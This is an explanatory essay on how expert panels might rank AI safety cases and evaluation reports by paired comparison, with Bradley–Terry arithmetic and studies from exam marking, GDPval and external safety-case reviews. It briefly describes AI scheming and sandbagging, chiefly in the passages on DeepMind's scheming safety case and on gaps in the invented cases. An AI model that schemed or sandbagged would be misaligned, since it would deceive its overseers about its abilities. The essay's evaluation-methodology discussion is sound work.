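# How expert panels compare AI safety cases and evaluation reports in pairs

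## What a panel compares, and how paired choices become a ranking

Paired comparison ranks a set of items by quality. Judges see two items at a time and choose the better one, without giving marks. A statistical model then uses all the choices to estimate a score for each item, and the scores give the ranking. Early psychologists used the method to study how people perceive weights and shades of grey. Educational researchers, who call it comparative judgement, now use it to grade essays, mathematics scripts and other work that marking schemes assess poorly. In principle, it can also rank the documents in which AI developers and evaluators argue about whether a system is safe. A panel that tries this faces problems that essay graders rarely have, mostly because the documents are long.

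A panel may compare safety cases or evaluation reports. A safety case is a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Aviation and nuclear power have long relied on safety cases, and *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett et al., 2024) proposed them for the most capable AI systems. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu et al., 2026) divides a case into claim, argument and evidence. If a company wants its engineers to use an AI coding agent on its internal network, the claim might be that the agent cannot carry out a damaging cyberattack from there. The argument would be that such an attack requires a chain of difficult intrusion steps, and that an agent that fails at the steps cannot complete the chain. The evidence would be test results for each step. An evaluation report sets out how evaluators tested an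 AI system, what they found and what they concluded. For the same agent, the evaluators might describe forty intrusion tasks, record that the agent solved only three of the easiest, and conclude that supervised use is reasonable until the next model update. Such a report often supplies the evidence for a safety case.

Developers' own boards and senior staff are the first reviewers. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) continues. OpenAI described full safety cases as an aspiration, and The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* noted that the guidelines don't cover deployment. According to Bu Shuqing's *OpenAI releases AI training safety guidelines*, on the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, someone from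 another team writes a dissent report, the training team answers it, and senior leaders then review the case, each with a veto. Auditors and an internal oversight committee also get access. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) listed safety cases among the processes already introduced, with a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board overseeing safety decisions. Among outside evaluators, METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports, and a six-person team examined Google DeepMind's public safety case in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026). Under California's SB 53, companies design their own risk practices and disclose the evidence, and public bodies have powers to check it. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) report similar frameworks in New York and Illinois, and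 say California still has to strengthen its supply of evaluators and assessors.

### Where competing documents come from

In all these arrangements, reviewers decide whether a single document is good enough. A ranking becomes useful when several documents are candidates for the same place.

Rival arguments are the most obvious source of pairs. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sorts the arguments open to a developer into four kinds: the system is unable to cause a catastrophe; the control measures are strong enough; the system is trustworthy although it could do harm; and, for much more powerful systems, credible AI advisers vouch for it. Which of these a developer can use depends on the system. Anthropic has sketched safety cases for a hypothetical model whose developers cannot rule out that it could cause a catastrophe. An argument from inability is weak for such a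 model, and one team in the company might build a case on control while another builds one on trustworthiness. Rival cases can also reach opposite conclusions, as when DeepMind's outside reviewers drew up counter-cases. A reviewer who compares a case with a counter-case is deciding which conclusion is better supported, not which of two cases for deployment is better made.

A panel can also compare drafts of the same argument. Lee and colleagues expect developers to update a safety case with every round of design and testing, and OpenAI's dissent report requires a training team to reply to criticism, so an argument soon has several versions. A panel that compares the new draft with the old one, without knowing which is which, can find out whether the revision improved the argument or only lengthened it.

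A developer may also have a human-written and an AI-written version of the same document. In a similar comparison from scientific peer review, *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed reviews of papers from *Nature*-family journals, written by human referees and by three language models. All three models did better than the lowest-rated human referee on the significance of the issues raised, but none differed significantly from that referee on correctness. This difference is visible because the scientists rated each quality separately. If they had only chosen the better review in each pair, each choice would have combined the two qualities.

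Finally, several evaluators may test the same system and submit separate reports, and they won't always use terms the same way. Lee and colleagues warn that two teams may mean substantially different things by "robustness claim", so a reviewer has to work out what each team means before comparing their reports.

### Eight safety cases and eight reviewers

In an invented example, a developer wants to deploy one system for one use, and eight teams have each written a safety case for that deployment, labelled A to H. The cases need to cover the same deployment because, if A and B concerned different systems, a reviewer might prefer A for its safer system even if A was poorly argued. The ranking would then mix the quality of the systems with the quality of the cases.

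The panel has eight reviewers. Each needs one hour to read a document, so a fresh pair, meaning two documents the reviewer has not read before, takes two hours. There are n(n − 1)/2 possible pairs of n documents, so eight documents make 28 pairs. Judging each pair once, always from a fresh reading, takes the panel 56 hours, or seven hours per reviewer. One hour per document is optimistic for a real safety case, since the outside review of DeepMind's took about four person-months.

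Marking would take about as long as comparing. If all eight reviewers read all eight cases and gave each a mark out of ten, they would spend 64 hours and produce eight marks per case. The paired reading takes 56 hours and puts each case into seven judgements. In schools, by contrast, judges often choose between two scripts much faster than a marker can score one. With long documents, reading takes nearly all the time under either method, so the argument for comparing has to depend on the quality of the choices.

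### Thurstone's scale

Advocates of comparative judgement usually trace that argument to the American psychologist Louis Thurstone. Jones and Davies (2023), in *Comparative judgement in education research*, cite him for the assumption that people are consistent in relative judgements but not in absolute ones. For example, people's estimates of a single object's weight vary, but they agree on which of two objects is heavier.

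Thurstone's *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927) starts from the fact that comparisons fluctuate too. The same person, looking at the same two samples of handwriting on different occasions, does not always prefer the same one. Thurstone used this fluctuation to measure how far apart the samples are in perceived quality. If people prefer one sample almost every time, the two are far apart, and if the choices split evenly, they are close together. He did not argue there that comparing is easier than scoring.

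In Thurstone's account, each look at a sample gives the observer an impression of its quality, and these impressions scatter around a typical value. He defined the scale so that the scatter follows the bell-shaped normal curve. The observer prefers whichever sample makes the better impression at that moment, so the share of choices that go to one sample determines the distance between the two typical values. The simplest version of the law assumes that every sample has the same scatter and that the two impressions do not influence each other. The distance, in units of that scatter, is then the point on the normal curve that matches the observed share, multiplied by the square root of two. If 73% of the choices go to the first sample, the point is 0.61 and the distance is about 0.87. Thurstone thought this version fit for "rather coarse scaling".

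He also wrote that the step from one observer to a group is safe if the group is "not split in some curious way" by prejudices about particular elements of what it judges. A panel on AI safety could easily split like that. Suppose that four of eight reviewers distrust any argument that relies on reading a model's written reasoning, and the other four accept such arguments. When they compare a case that relies on such an argument with one that doesn't, they may divide four to four. The two documents will then come out equal in quality on the scale, which hides the disagreement between the two groups.

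*Critiquing the rationales for using comparative judgement* (Kelly, Richardson and Isaacs, 2022) found only thin evidence that people compare better than they score. Researchers who make the claim rarely cite anything except Thurstone and the experimental psychologist Donald Laming. Laming held that all judgements are comparisons of one thing with another, but he added that they are "little better than ordinal", and he spent much of the same book on how flawed human judgement is. Thurstone worked with materials that a person can take in almost at once, such as handwriting and short statements, which is not possible with two safety cases. Kelly and colleagues repeat a warning from the assessment researcher Tom Bramley that, with long texts, judges may fall back on an internal standard, which pairing should in theory have made unnecessary.

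The study *How do judges in comparative judgement exercises make their judgements* includes observations of examiners who thought aloud while they compared scripts. The *Editorial* (2022) of the same journal issue reports that some of them found marking the only way to reach a choice, although they had been told not to mark. A reviewer comparing two documents that each take an hour to read will probably do something similar, forming an opinion of the first, writing it down, and then reading the second with the note at hand.

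A better reason to compare in pairs is that it cancels differences in reviewers' severity, regardless of the psychology behind their choices. Suppose a severe reviewer would give safety case A five out of ten and B four, and a lenient one would give them eight and seven. If the severe reviewer marks only A and the lenient one marks only B, B wins by seven to five, although both think A is better. If each had compared the two, both would have chosen A. The advantage is largest when each reviewer reads only part of the set, because when everyone marks everything, an analyst can correct for severity afterwards.

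There is also evidence that the choices carry information about quality. Jones and Inglis (2023), in *The validity of comparative judgement*, replied to the critique by agreeing that researchers have to test the method's validity in each new setting, and pointed to their own group's tests. In mathematics and science, scores from paired choices correlated positively, and often highly, with marks from scoring rubrics. When research mathematicians and people who had not studied mathematics since the age of 16 judged the same work, the second group's judgements were unreliable and agreed only modestly with the experts'. The tests concerned students' work and mathematical texts, so the results are encouraging but not conclusive for safety cases.

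### The Bradley–Terry model

Thurstone's normal curve makes for awkward computation, and most researchers now use a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It gives each document i a quality score q_i and derives from two scores the chance that a reviewer prefers one document to the other:

P(i beats j) = exp(q_i) / (exp(q_i) + exp(q_j))

Here exp is the exponential function. Suppose safety case A has a score of 0.8 and safety case B a score of −0.2. Then exp(0.8) is 2.23 and exp(−0.2) is 0.82, and the chance that a reviewer prefers A is 2.23 / (2.23 + 0.82), or 73%. Of the eight reviewers, about six would choose A and two B.

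The chance depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding five to both leaves it at 73%. The odds on A are its chance of winning divided by its chance of losing, about 2.7 to 1. The natural logarithm of those odds is 1, which is the difference between 0.8 and −0.2, so statisticians say that the scores lie on a log-odds scale. A difference of 0 means an even chance, 0.5 means 62%, 2 means 88% and 3 means 95%.

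The spacing between scores is more informative to a panel than their order alone. Jones and Davies give fictional scores of 1.65, 1.54 and −0.72 for three pieces of student work. By the formula, the first would beat the second only 53% of the time, so the two are almost tied, but it would beat the third 91% of the time.

The Bradley–Terry scale has no meaningful zero. A panel can rank eight poor safety cases as readily as eight good ones, and the top-ranked case may still be inadequate. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, observe that authors often state the top-level claim of a safety case as a yes or no, for example that deployment does not pose unacceptable risk, and that such a definite statement is often impossible in practice. A Bradley–Terry score does not settle whether the risk is acceptable either, because it only places the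 documents in relation to each other.

To get scores from the choices, a computer works backwards through the formula. It starts with rough guesses based on wins and losses, then adjusts them until the recorded choices are as probable as possible under the model. The model can then predict choices between documents that nobody has compared. In a separate example, suppose six of eight reviewers prefer document X to document Y, and six of eight prefer Y to document Z. The odds are 3 to 1 each time, and the natural logarithm of 3 is about 1.1, so X scores 1.1 above Y and Y scores 1.1 above Z. X therefore scores 2.2 above Z, and the model predicts that reviewers would prefer X to Z nine times out of ten.

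That prediction assumes that quality can be measured on a single scale. Reviewers might instead prefer Z to X, perhaps because Z covers a hazard that X leaves out. If X beats Y, Y beats Z and Z beats X, all by the same margin, the model's best fit gives all three documents the same score.

A panel could also just count wins. This gives the same order as the model when every document meets every other equally often. If the schedule is uneven, a document can win more often because it met weak opponents, and the model corrects for this. The gain in practice is moderate. *Comparative judgement without the fancy statistics* reanalysed published studies and found that raw scores made the results less reliable and valid in about a fifth of cases.

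A position effect occurs when a reviewer's choice depends on which document they see first. In a sparse design, the panel judges only some of the possible pairs, linked so that every document can still be placed on one scale. Reliability is how similar the ranking would be with other reviewers or other judgements.

### The missing study

As of the end of 2026, no published study appears to have had a panel rank competing AI safety cases by comparing them in pairs.

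Large panels of experts have assessed AI risks, but not by comparing documents in pairs. For MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 272 experts used the Delphi method, in which people answer in rounds and see a summary of the group's earlier answers. Paired comparison does have uses in risk analysis. van Dorp's *An overview of Paired Comparison Methods* presents it as one of the tools for expert judgement, which analysts need because rare, severe accidents leave too little data for ordinary statistics. In that work, experts help estimate how likely accidents are rather than rank documents.

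The closest study is *ProReviewer* (2026), which concerns an AI system that writes reviews of scientific papers. Five experts, all of whom had reviewed for leading AI conferences, saw a paper with two anonymous reviews and chose the one with the better feedback. Each expert made five choices on each of 30 papers, 150 in all. Five systems had written the reviews, which makes ten possible pairs, so each paper covered half of them. The pairs rotated from paper to paper so that all ten came up, each system appeared twice per paper, and a coin flip decided which review came first. The researchers later added two more systems and compared them only with ProReviewer. They then fitted one Bradley–Terry model to both rounds, which placed the new systems on the same scale as the others without comparing them with every system.

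A safety panel could copy most of that procedure but could not count on equally steady results. The experts were ranking five systems, each with reviews of many papers, so one eccentric choice about one paper had little effect on a system's score. In the invented example, each team has written only one safety case. With one judgement per pair, each case's place in the ranking depends on seven choices, each based on two hours of reading.

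## Deciding whether paired comparison fits the question

Before a panel spends 56 hours on paired reading, it should check that the developer needs a ranking. Paired comparison suits a developer who will pick one of eight safety cases and wants to know which is best. If the developer wants to know what each case leaves out, reviewers can score the cases against a rubric, a fixed list of criteria with a scale for each. If the developer wants to know whether one argument holds, a team has to examine that case step by step in a structured review.

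### Scoring against a rubric

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, 2026) uses a rubric to score twelve AI companies' safety frameworks, the policies in which the companies set out how they will identify and limit catastrophic risks. The rubric has 65 criteria, which draw on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One criterion is whether the company states the maximum risk it will accept in each area, perhaps as a number of deaths. A company scores 0% on a criterion if its framework does not mention the matter, 50% if it covers it with important gaps, and 100% if the treatment is exemplary. Firm commitments earn more than phrases such as "may consider".

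One researcher scored three of the four groups of criteria, a second scored the fourth, and two more checked all the scores for consistency. The team reviewed over 100 pages of frameworks and wrote more than 100,000 words of reasons and suggestions. Anthropic came first with 34% and Cohere last with 8%, and the median was 18%. Because the team scored each criterion separately, it could calculate that a company adopting the best provisions of all twelve frameworks would reach 54%, which it could not have done from paired choices between whole documents.

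Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that their scores measure whether a commitment is present, not how good it is. A company can score well for defining the level of capability at which extra safeguards apply, yet set that level so high that a dangerous model could be released without them. It can also score well for promising outside audits, then hire auditors who lack the expertise. The scores also don't measure whether companies keep their commitments. For instance, xAI had committed to sharing evaluation results but released Grok 4 without a model card.

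Giving credit for a section just because it is there is a bigger problem with safety cases, which, as Buhl and colleagues stress, have to do more than list good practices. Suppose all eight teams in the invented example include a section on sandbagging, which is when an AI system deliberately does worse on a test than it could. A rubric that gives credit just for including the section scores all eight the same, even if only two of the sections are convincing.

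The final order also depends on the weights. SaferAI weighted its four groups of criteria equally, and Meta finished ahead of Google DeepMind, 21% to 20%. Doubling the weight of the risk treatment group, where DeepMind did better, would have put DeepMind ahead. AI Lab Watch, an index that covers more than the written frameworks, gave DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%.

A panel can use a rubric to grade quality directly. In *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks*, Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) propose seven criteria graded from A to F, including how likely a framework is to keep risks acceptable if the company follows it. They concede that many of their criteria are hard to measure objectively, that graders may be inconsistent, and that the six grades may be hard to tell apart. So the closer a criterion is to what the panel wants to know, the more the score depends on who gives it.

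*Assessing a Safety Case* (Schnelle, Favaro and colleagues, 2026) offers tables for scoring safety cases for automated driving. Assessors score each claim on whether the developer has specified the necessary process and on whether the developer has carried it out, and they rate the evidence separately. Schnelle and colleagues describe the result as a starting point and "not conclusive on its own".

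Since scoring involves judgement, a panel needs a way to settle disagreements. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) checks evaluation reports from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind against STREAM, a checklist for reporting tests of chemical and biological knowledge. For most of the tests, two analysts independently judged whether the report satisfied each criterion fully, partly or not at all, and wrote down why. All three authors then reviewed the judgements together, resolving most disagreements by discussion and a few by majority vote. They sent the results to the companies' safety teams for comment before finalising them.

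A checklist also directs attention to details that a general reading can miss. OpenAI reported that its model o3 scored 59% on a virology test, the same as the earlier o1, using a version in which the model picks a single answer. SecureBio, which developed the test, later recommended a harder version in which the model must select every correct answer. On that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. STREAM includes an item on departures from a test's standard method, so an analyst who follows it has to look for this kind of difference.

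In the invented example, two reviewers per case would need 16 hours of reading, plus time for scoring and discussion.

### Taking one case apart

In 2026, six outside reviewers examined a Google DeepMind safety case about scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend. DeepMind argued that a model could cause severe harm this way only if it had both the stealth of a top human expert and a basic awareness of its own situation. It cited test results to show that Gemini 2.5 Pro fell short of this.

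*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* describes a review in which each reviewer worked about one day a week for three months. The reviewers first read the case separately and noted their concerns. They then checked its scope and logic, worked out how the model could do severe harm, weighed the test results and wrote counter-cases. Throughout, they tried to show that the system was not safe to deploy, to counter the natural bias of the case's authors towards concluding that it was.

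Many of the faults the reviewers found were omissions. DeepMind had not defined severe harm, so the reviewers had to define it themselves as losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from one incident. DeepMind also had not ruled out sandbagging, and although it limited its claim to internal deployment, it did not make clear which teams would use the model or whether "internal" included all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees.

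Other faults were in the reasoning. DeepMind assumed that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm, and inferred that an AI system under similar oversight would need exceptional stealth to cause such harm. The reviewers pointed to the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024, when a faulty configuration update crashed 8.5 million Windows machines without any stealth. They also concluded that the tests only weakly supported the claim that the model lacked the relevant abilities in real deployment.

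Nobody seems to have tested whether a reviewer choosing between two documents would have found the same faults, but some seem easier to find than others. If one case defines severe harm and the other does not, a reader of both will probably notice. The DeepMind reviewers also say that they found grounds for rejecting the case very early, so an hour of reading can turn up serious problems. But if neither case deals with sandbagging, comparing them won't prompt the reviewer to think of it. The CrowdStrike example was even harder to find, because someone had to doubt a premise and look for a counterexample outside the document, which a reviewer with two hours for two documents is unlikely to do.

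A reviewer who spots a fault in one case may still choose that case because the other is worse. DeepMind's case might well have won most comparisons. Its critics called the argument clearly presented and the tests thoughtful, and they found it unusually explicit compared with most public justifications for deploying a frontier model. A panel could have been right to rank it first among those, but DeepMind would have learned nothing about the gaps from the ranking.

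Structured review also has weaknesses. Reviewing eight cases at four person-months each would take 32 person-months. The findings also depend on what one team thinks to look for, and without a second team nobody can say how many of the faults another six people would have found. The DeepMind reviewers applied the standards of a real deployment decision, although they could not establish whether DeepMind had used the case for one or had published it only as research. If a different team reviewed each of the eight cases, the developer would have eight lists of faults and no common scale for comparing them.

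### What paired comparison achieved with history essays

Holmes, Black and Morin tested paired comparison against marking in *Marking reliability studies 2017*, written for Ofqual, which regulates exams in England. They used 60 answers to each of three AS-level history questions that asked students to analyse sources. Markers disagree a good deal about such answers. The rankings of two markers correlated at only about 0.53 on average, where 1 would mean the same order.

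Between 12 and 15 examiners worked on each question. They spent a day learning what the exam paper's principal examiner regarded as a good answer. Each then judged about 60 random pairs of answers, shown side by side on a screen. They also ranked all the answers by hand, and an earlier study supplied ordinary marks.

Each answer appeared in about 23 to 27 judgements. The paired rankings had a reliability of 0.87 or 0.88, where 1 means the scores contain no random error. They agreed well with the order of the averaged marks (correlation about 0.85). The two methods predicted the students' results on the other part of the qualification about equally well.

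Judgements averaged five minutes each, so the 705 for one of the questions took about 60 hours. To see how few judgements would have been enough, Holmes and colleagues repeatedly drew smaller random samples. With about four judgements per answer, the ranking predicted the other results as well as a single marker's did, and with five it matched the average of two markers. By their estimate, comparing pairs was about as quick as single marking and quicker than double marking, but they had not timed the marking and assumed it took about as long as ranking by hand.

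In its post *Comparative Judgement is a better predictor of marks than marking*, No More Marking, the company whose software the examiners used, claims from this result that comparative judgement is as reliable as single marking after four judgements per script and as double marking after five. It still recommends at least ten. But Holmes and colleagues had found that the method matched marking in prediction, not reliability. They also warned that with four judgements per script the statistical model was at the limit of working at all, so a panel would need a safety margin.

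The invented panel could not copy the full Ofqual schedule. Twenty-three judgements per case would mean 92 in all, but a reviewer who reads two new cases for each judgement runs out of unread cases after four judgements. Reviewers could make only 32 of the 92 judgements from fresh reading and would rely on notes and memory for the rest. With seven judgements per case, the panel should not count on a reliability near 0.87.

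### Is it only multiple marking?

The paired ranking's reliability of 0.87 is not directly comparable with the correlation of 0.53 between markers, because the two figures measure different things. The paired ranking also pooled the views of a dozen or more people. Benton and Gallacher (2018) argue in *Is comparative judgement just a quick form of multiple marking?* that this pooling accounts for most of the benefit of paired comparison.

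Benton and Gallacher used 150 English essays of about 500 words each. Sixteen judges had compared the essays in random pairs, and 17 other examiners had marked all of them. Benton and Gallacher replaced each judge's choice with an artificial one based on the marks. For example, the first judge had compared essays 131 and 20, so they counted whichever essay the first marker had given more marks as the winner. They then ran the usual statistical model on the artificial choices. The resulting scores predicted the students' results in other English assessments about as well as the scores from real comparisons did, so placing two essays side by side had not in itself led to better decisions.

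Almost half of the advantage of random pairs over single marking disappeared when Benton and Gallacher statistically adjusted the single marks for how severe each marker was and how widely they spread their marks. The paired exercise took roughly as long as marking every essay three times, yet predicted the other results only as well as double marking.

One reply is that paired comparison is meant to pool judgements. The exam board AQA says in *Comparative Judgement* that the method's biggest advantage is that many different examiners judge each piece of work. Another reply is that paired comparison is faster. Each comparison took 3.5 minutes and covered two essays, while marking one essay took about seven minutes, so paired comparison gathered judgements four times as fast. Benton and Gallacher accept that so many judgements may be possible because the task is simple. They also point out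 that theirs is a single study of one kind of essay. Holmes and colleagues found a result more favourable to paired comparison on time, although both teams had to estimate how long marking takes.

Paired comparison saves little time when each document takes an hour to read, because reviewers must read the documents before they can compare them. If all eight reviewers have time to read all eight cases, marks out of ten, corrected for how severely each reviewer marks, would probably rank the cases about as well as paired comparison. Paired comparison makes more sense if each reviewer can read only some of the cases, or if the panel cannot agree on what seven out of ten means.

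A ranking can also be reliable but based on the wrong criterion. *Critiquing the rationales for using comparative judgement* cites a study in which students and teachers judged the same reports of a chemistry experiment. The students favoured factual recall and the teachers favoured scientific explanation, but both groups' rankings had a reliability of nearly 0.9. Similarly, a panel of machine-learning engineers might consistently rank safety cases by technical sophistication.

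The choices alone would not reveal this. In *Judges' views on pairwise comparative judgement and rank ordering*, Walland (2022) lists less diagnostic detail and less clarity about how examiners made their judgements among the method's main disadvantages. Holmes and colleagues suggest that examiners could justify each decision in writing, but worry about the volume of text. That concern is fair for 705 judgements, but a safety panel making 28 has little excuse for not asking for reasons.

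### When all eight cases are unacceptable

Suppose all eight teams rely on test results, none addresses sandbagging, and the system could do serious damage if it had hidden its abilities. Then none of the cases justifies deployment. The reviewers still have to choose in all 28 pairs, and they will choose by whatever differs, such as the number of tests or the clarity of the writing. If A comes first with a score of 0.8 and H comes last with −1.1, the Bradley–Terry formula gives an 87% probability that a reviewer would prefer A to H. A hurried executive could easily mistake that for strong support for A.

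Now suppose every team adds the same convincing evidence against sandbagging. All eight cases improve, and some may become acceptable. If the differences between them stay the same, so do the scores, and the developer cannot tell from the ranking which of the two situations it is in. More reviewers would only make the scores more precise. Ranking in packs, where each reviewer orders several documents at once, has the same limit.

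After each pair, the panel could ask whether either case would be acceptable. That would address the problem, but the answers are absolute judgements, so they bring back the differences in severity between panellists that pairing cancels.

### Reference documents

Another remedy is for the panel to include reference documents, such as one safety case that a competent body has already accepted and one that it has rejected, without telling the reviewers which they are. Suppose the accepted reference scores 1.4 and the rejected one 0.3. Safety case B, at −0.2, falls below the rejected reference. A, at 0.8, lies between the two, and the model predicts that reviewers would prefer the accepted reference to A 65% of the time. A is the best of the eight, but the comparison gives the developer no good reason to treat it as acceptable.

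With ten documents there are 45 pairs instead of 28. If each reviewer judges five pairs of documents they haven't read yet, the panel covers 40 pairs in 80 hours. By then every reviewer has read all ten documents, so the reviewers can judge the last five pairs from their notes.

The Ofqual study offers some support for the idea. The principal examiners picked six or seven reference answers for each question, spaced along the scale of quality. When Holmes and colleagues mixed these into the paired set, the comparisons ranked them in the same order as the principal examiners had on all three questions. But the examiners had discussed the same answers in training, so some may have remembered the order. Exam boards have a related problem when they decide where a grade begins. Research Matters (2022) includes a summary of pilots in which the board OCR used comparative judgement for this.

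Using previously judged safety cases as references only works if the earlier verdicts were sound. If a regulator accepted a weak case, the panel will compare new cases against too low a standard. Settled verdicts on AI safety cases are also scarce, and a reference has to concern a similar system in a similar use. Otherwise, reviewers may prefer the reference because its system is safer. A developer could use the case it accepted for the previous version of the same system, but that case may set the standard too low if the new version has more dangerous abilities.

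A harder problem is that acceptability may not lie on the same scale as preference. A reviewer comparing two documents can let good testing make up for a vague scope. A deployment decision often doesn't allow such trade-offs, because one fatal gap is enough to reject a case. A polished case with a fatal gap could still beat most of the others, including the accepted reference. If the rejected reference ranks above the accepted one, the panel should take that as a warning that its preferences do not follow acceptability.

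Choosing references near the borderline is also difficult. If the accepted case is very strong and the rejected one very weak, most of the eight will fall between them and the developer will learn little. Borderline references would be more informative, but experts disagree about them, and Holmes and colleagues advise against hard-to-judge references because they define the scale poorly. Whatever references the panel uses, someone should still examine the winning case for fatal gaps before the developer relies on it.

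| What the developer needs to know | Procedure | Work in the invented example | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| What each case covers and omits | Rubric, with two reviewers per case | 16 hours of reading, plus scoring and discussion | Weak sections get credit for being there |
| Whether one argument holds | Structured review | About four person-months per case, at the pace of the DeepMind review | The team misses what it does not think to look for |
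| Which of the eight is best | Paired comparison | 56 hours | All eight may be unacceptable |
| How the best compares with an accepted case | Paired comparison with two reference documents | 80 hours | The earlier verdicts may be wrong or out of date |
| Whether to deploy on the strength of the best case | Paired comparison, then structured review of the winner | 56 hours, plus about four person-months | A sounder case may have lost to a better-written one |

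## Preparing the documents, the question and the panel

Before the reviewers start judging, the organisers choose the question, format the documents and select the panel. These choices affect how easily a better-written safety case can beat a sounder one.

### Expert comparison in GDPval

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) is a detailed account of experts comparing work that takes about as long to assess as two short safety cases. It tested AI models on tasks from 44 occupations, including law, nursing and software development. Each task consisted of a request, often with reference files, and took a professional about seven hours on average. An expert in the occupation and an AI model each did the task, and other experts in that occupation compared the results.

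Experts needed at least four years' experience to join the project, and the average was 14. They also had to pass a video interview, a background check, a training course and a quiz. Graders saw the request, the reference files and two or more unlabelled pieces of work. They ranked the work and gave detailed written reasons. A comparison took over an hour on average, and an expert who was new to a task needed 109 minutes. The workload is similar in the invented example, where a fresh pair takes two hours.

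To measure agreement, Patwardhan and colleagues scored each grade 1 if the expert preferred the model's work, 0 if the expert preferred the human's, and 0.5 for a tie. The agreement between two experts is 1 minus the difference between their scores, so it is 1 if they made the same choice, 0 if they made opposite choices, and 0.5 if only one of them called a tie. Average agreement was 70.8%.

Two experts choosing at random would agree 50% of the time. Leaving ties aside, agreement of about 71% is what you would get if each expert picked the generally favoured piece of work 82% of the time, because two such experts would agree with probability 0.82² + 0.18², or just over 0.70. If the invented panel did equally well, about five of its 28 judgements would go against what most reviewers would have chosen. It might do worse, because eight teams at one company, all writing about the same system,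 would probably produce more closely matched pairs. In GDPval, agreement was highest for the weakest models, whose work was easy to tell from a professional's.

Because expert grading is slow and expensive, OpenAI also trained an automated grader, based on GPT-5, to compare work as the experts did. It agreed with the experts 65.7% of the time. Experts agreed with each other about five points more often, and that gap is a quarter of the difference between their agreement rate and the 50% expected by chance. The automated grader agreed less with experts about work by OpenAI's stronger models, which fits earlier findings that language models often favour their own output. It also had no internet access and could run only Python, and OpenAI marked 12 of the 220 published tasks as ungradable. Patwardhan and colleagues still recommend using human experts.

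### Wording the question

In studies of exam scripts, examiners usually get a broad question. *How do judges in comparative judgement exercises make their judgements* gives the example "which script exhibits the best overall performance?" Examiners can work with this question because they have all marked the same exam against the same mark scheme. Safety reviewers lack this shared background, so if the organisers ask "which is better?", one reviewer may reasonably choose the more readable case and another the one with more tests.

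The question "Which gives stronger grounds for believing the claim?" directs reviewers to the argument and the evidence. But a reviewer who already believes the claim may find almost any case for it convincing, so the instructions should tell reviewers to set aside what they know about the system from elsewhere.

The question also requires all eight cases to support the same claim, and the wording of that claim can favour one kind of argument. For the coding agent in the earlier example, claiming that it *cannot* cause a damaging cyberattack gives a team that argues from inability an advantage over a team that relies on monitoring and restricted access. Both teams can argue that the agent *will not* cause one. The claim should also define "damaging". Otherwise each team will probably set its own threshold, as DeepMind's outside reviewers had to do for severe harm.

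Organisers then have to decide whether panellists make one overall choice per pair or a separate choice for each criterion. Panellists making an overall choice may favour a document for the wrong strength. In GDPval, Claude Opus 4.1 came out best overall and stood out for formatting and slide layout, while GPT-5 stood out for accuracy. Good layout matters in many of the jobs GDPval covers, but a safety panel would want accuracy to count for far more.

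Separate choices on scope, argument and evidence would show such differences, and they take little extra time because the reviewer has already read both cases. But someone has to decide how much each criterion counts, which is the problem SaferAI had with its rubric. A reviewer who prefers A overall may also tick A on every criterion. If the criteria come first, reviewers may just add up the ticks. It therefore seems best to ask for the overall choice first, use it for the ranking, and treat the choices by criterion as an explanation.

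Whether to allow ties is also a matter of judgement. The Bradley–Terry formula does not cover them, but an analyst can count a tie as half a win for each document. When each pair is judged only once, this is fairer to two equally good documents than a forced choice, which gives one of them a full win by chance. But a slight preference after two hours of reading is still informative, and a reviewer who dislikes hard choices might call a tie on half of their pairs. A compromise is to require a choice and let the reviewer mark it as close. The analyst can then check whether the ranking changes when close choices are counted as ties.

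For the invented panel, the instruction could read as follows:

> Both safety cases argue for this claim: "Until the next model update, the coding agent, used by the company's engineers under the controls in the deployment plan, will not cause a cyberattack that stops a company service for more than a day or exposes customer data." Read both cases in the order given, then choose the one that gives you stronger grounds for believing the claim. Assume you know nothing about the agent beyond what is in the two cases and the shared evidence folder. Do not give marks or count sections. Ignore style, layout and length unless they stop you from following the argument. You must choose one case, but you may mark the choice as close. After choosing, write down: (1) the argument step or piece of evidence that decided your choice, with its page number; (2) which case is stronger on scope, on argument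 and on evidence; (3) the most serious weakness of the case you chose; (4) any gap in either case that would alone be enough to reject it; and (5) which team you think wrote each case, if you have a guess, and why. Do not discuss the cases with anyone until the whole panel has finished.

The third and fourth answers record information that a choice alone leaves out. OpenAI had other experts review work by GPT-5 that had lost to a professional's. They most often judged GPT-5's work acceptable but weaker. About 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", and in 23% the second expert thought GPT-5's work was better. If the answers take ten minutes per pair, they add less than five hours to the panel's 56 hours.

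### Giving reviewers comparable documents

All eight cases must cover the same deployment, so the organisers should settle its details before the teams start writing. These include whether a person approves every command or the agent works unsupervised overnight.

Reviewers also need equal access to the evidence behind each case. Graders in GDPval had the reference files for each task and could check the work against them. If team A attaches its full test logs and team B cites a database that reviewers cannot open, reviewers can check only team A's evidence.

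*MedCaseAgent* (Chu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) shows how condensing a case can hide a conflict in the records. The paper's AI system writes reports on patients with rare diseases, and clinicians assessing the reports could check them against hospital records. In one child's records, a summary gave the strength of a magnetic brain stimulation treatment as 90–100% of the level that makes a muscle twitch, but the treatment plan from the time recorded an intensity of 20% and a threshold of 25%. A condensed version of the case kept only the summary's figure, so readers of that version alone could not have noticed the conflict.

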